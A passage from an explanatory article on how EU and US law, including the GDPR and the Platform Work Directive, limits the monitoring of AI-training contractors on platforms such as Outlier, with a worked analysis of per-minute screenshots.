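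Scale could avoid much of the difficulty by offering everyone a short video call with a member of staff, who would compare the person with the passport by eye, so no software would have to measure the contractor's face. If a call takes five minutes, checking 10,000 people would take about 830 hours of staff time. That is affordable on projects that pay experts $100 an hour, but checking all 900,000 contractors every month would be expensive.

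### The right to see the evidence

Anyone in the EU can ask a company for a copy of their personal data. The company must also explain what it uses the data for, who receives it and how long it keeps it. A contractor whose account Outlier closes could request activity logs, quality scores and any screenshot that got them flagged. Scale could black out a client's secrets, but it couldn't refuse the whole request just because some of it was confidential.

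The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled that Uber had to explain automated decisions, including dismissals, to some of its drivers. Uber said employees had reviewed the dismissals, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. Scale warns contractors that automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, so it would need to show that somebody with the authority to overrule the software had looked at the evidence.

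Outlier's short storage period makes this right less useful. It normally deletes screen images after seven days, but it legally has a month to respond to a request. Scale keeps the images it selects for an investigation, but those may be only the ones that look suspicious. If Scale keeps one image from a three-hour task and deletes the other 179, the contractor loses the record of the ordinary work around the flagged minute. Platforms could solve this by keeping all the images from a session whenever they flag one, and deleting them once the dispute is over.

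### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, adds rules for companies that organise work through a website or app. It covers work done entirely online, although it became known as a law for delivery riders and drivers. Its preamble mentions microwork, in which a platform divides a job into small tasks such as tagging. The directive applies wherever the company is based, as long as the person does the work in the EU.

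*EU Platform Work Directive*, by Parekh and Bell, lists four conditions a platform must meet to fall under the directive: it provides its service at least partly online, does so at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Outlier seems to meet all four. Mercor could argue that it mainly recruits people for clients, who then run their own projects. But the directive only excludes sites that merely help workers and clients find each other, and Mercor also pays contractors and reviews their time logs.

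| Rule in the directive | Likely effect on AI-training platforms |
|---|---|
| No collecting data when someone isn't working or offering to work | Time-tracking software must stop when the session does |
| No processing of private conversations | Platforms need to keep personal messages out of screenshots |
| No processing of data on emotional or psychological state | Software may not use a webcam to judge a contractor's mood |
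| No identifying people by comparing their face with a database | A platform probably can't search all its accounts for the same face |
| A person must decide to suspend or close an account | Software can flag a contractor but not remove them |
| Written reasons, and a reply to a request for review within two weeks | Contractors learn what they are accused of and can answer |

These rules protect self-employed contractors as well as employees. The rule about faces still allows a platform to compare a contractor's selfie with their own passport, if the GDPR permits it. However, the rule would make it harder to catch someone like Mugo, who claimed to have lost 40 Outlier accounts. Comparing each selfie with the documents for that account can reveal an impostor, but it doesn't show that the same person is behind 40 accounts. The platform would have to rely on other evidence, such as shared devices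 or bank accounts.

The directive also makes it easier for contractors to claim that they are really employees. According to *EU Platform Work Directive* (Alvarado Caycho, 2026), the law will presume an employment relationship when the facts indicate that the platform controls and directs the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Each country decides which facts count as evidence of control and direction.

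Close monitoring could therefore be used against the platforms that do it. Compulsory time-tracking software and a company's power to deduct hours it considers idle both look like control. Even Outlier's rule against sharing accounts, which requires contractors to do every task themselves, may help them argue that they are employees. Barry Reynolds, an Irish employment lawyer whom Parekh and Bell quote, says that people who don't have to do the work personally can't be employees under Irish law.

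Platforms can reply that contractors can choose their hours, turn down tasks and work for competitors. Le Bonniec disputes how much freedom contractors have on Outlier: "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available." A court might see a specialist who occasionally works on a well-paid project as self-employed, and someone who works forty hours a week on Outlier as an employee.

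EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Earlier that year, Parekh and Bell described most of them as behind schedule, and several hadn't published a draft. It remains unclear whether France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria met the deadline. The European Commission can take a late country to court, but workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until their country passes the law, contractors mostly have to rely on the GDPR and existing employment law.

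### Contractors in the United States

American companies can usually monitor people who agree to it, and a contractor may have to agree in order to work. New York requires employers to notify employees in writing before monitoring their internet use or email, but the law doesn't require the monitoring to be necessary, and it may not cover independent contractors.

Illinois has the best-known law on biometric data. Before scanning someone's face, a company must explain why, say how long it will keep the scan, and get written permission. People can sue without proving harm, and can recover $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it broke the law recklessly or on purpose. A platform that scanned 2,000 people in Illinois without permission could owe $2 million to $10 million. Until 2024 it might have owed each person a separate payment for every scan, but the state changed the law to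 limit each person to one payment.

The Illinois law explicitly allows employers to make consent a condition of employment, so a well-drafted consent form may be all a platform needs there. The same form may be nearly worthless under the GDPR, because European regulators regard such consent with suspicion.

California gives contractors more rights than most states do. Since 2023 its privacy law has let them ask large companies for a copy of their data, much as the GDPR does. From January 2027, companies that let software make important decisions about work, including decisions on pay, assignments and termination, will also have to tell people about the software beforehand and explain on request how it reached a decision.

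Californians have also used the state's wiretapping law to challenge session replay on ordinary websites, with mixed results. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case by a woman whose visit to a pet-supply site had been recorded, because she hadn't shown that the recording had harmed her. A contractor might have a stronger case, since a replay of a working day reveals more than a replay of a visit to a shopping site. But the platform could argue that the contractor had agreed to the recording.

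Most of the known American lawsuits by AI-training contractors concern pay and employment status. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent business doing that kind of work. Scale would struggle to prove the second condition, because writing and rating AI training material is what it sells. The law exempts workers in some occupations, including certain lawyers and freelance writers, and courts decide their status with an older test that depends mainly on control.

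Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, relies on these rules in a class action against Scale in San Francisco. New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) reports that Scale allegedly promised $25 to $40 an hour and then used an algorithm to reduce what it paid. If this case or one of the cases against Surge AI and Mercor succeeds, the company could owe back pay and overtime, but it could still monitor the workers reclassified as employees.

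The federal Department of Labor investigated Scale and then dropped the case, according to Gazetteer SF. That doesn't settle the California lawsuits, because federal wage law makes it easier than California law to classify workers as contractors. Scale says it works hard to pay contributors fairly and will defend itself against inaccurate claims.

### Screenshots as a test case

Nobody has yet challenged Outlier's screen recorder in the noyb cases, but it shows how hard it can be to judge whether monitoring is necessary. Scale has a reasonable argument, because neither gold tasks nor text detectors can reliably show who wrote a rubric, and contractors who object can look for another project.

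A critic who accepts all of that can still ask why Scale needs an image every minute. Suppose a contractor cheats by keeping a chatbot open for ten minutes of a three-hour task. An image every minute, 180 in all, would almost certainly catch it. Twelve images at random times would catch it about half the time. But if the contractor did this on five tasks, twelve random images per task would catch them at least once 97% of the time. Scale could therefore find most regular cheats with a fifteenth of the images.

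Scale's best answer is that some harm takes only a single act. A contractor can copy a client's unpublished test questions into a private document in less than a minute, and twelve random images would probably miss it. That might justify frequent images on a few very sensitive projects, but it is a weaker reason to use them on a project about everyday cooking questions, for example.

Scale could also record only the window in which the contractor works. This would keep out most private messages, but it would miss a chatbot in another window. A log of edits on Outlier's own page would help detect some of that chatbot use by revealing pasted answers.

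The closest precedent favours the critics. In December 2024 France's regulator fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring, which included constant filming and software that took regular screenshots of employees' computers. The software also recorded periods without typing or mouse movement as inactivity, which the company could deduct from wages. The regulator objected that the screenshots could capture personal emails and passwords. Scale can point out that its contractors choose whether to join a monitored project, and that fraud by strangers is a bigger risk than idleness in an office. But the contractors mostly use their own computers, which probably hold more private material than an office machine.

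On this evidence, occasional screenshots on expert projects look defensible in Europe, but taking one every minute would need a specific reason. Scale would find it hardest to defend automatic penalties based on a single screenshot. A screenshot of a chatbot next to a half-written rubric doesn't show whether the contractor was copying an answer, checking a word or, on many projects, using the chatbot as the task required.
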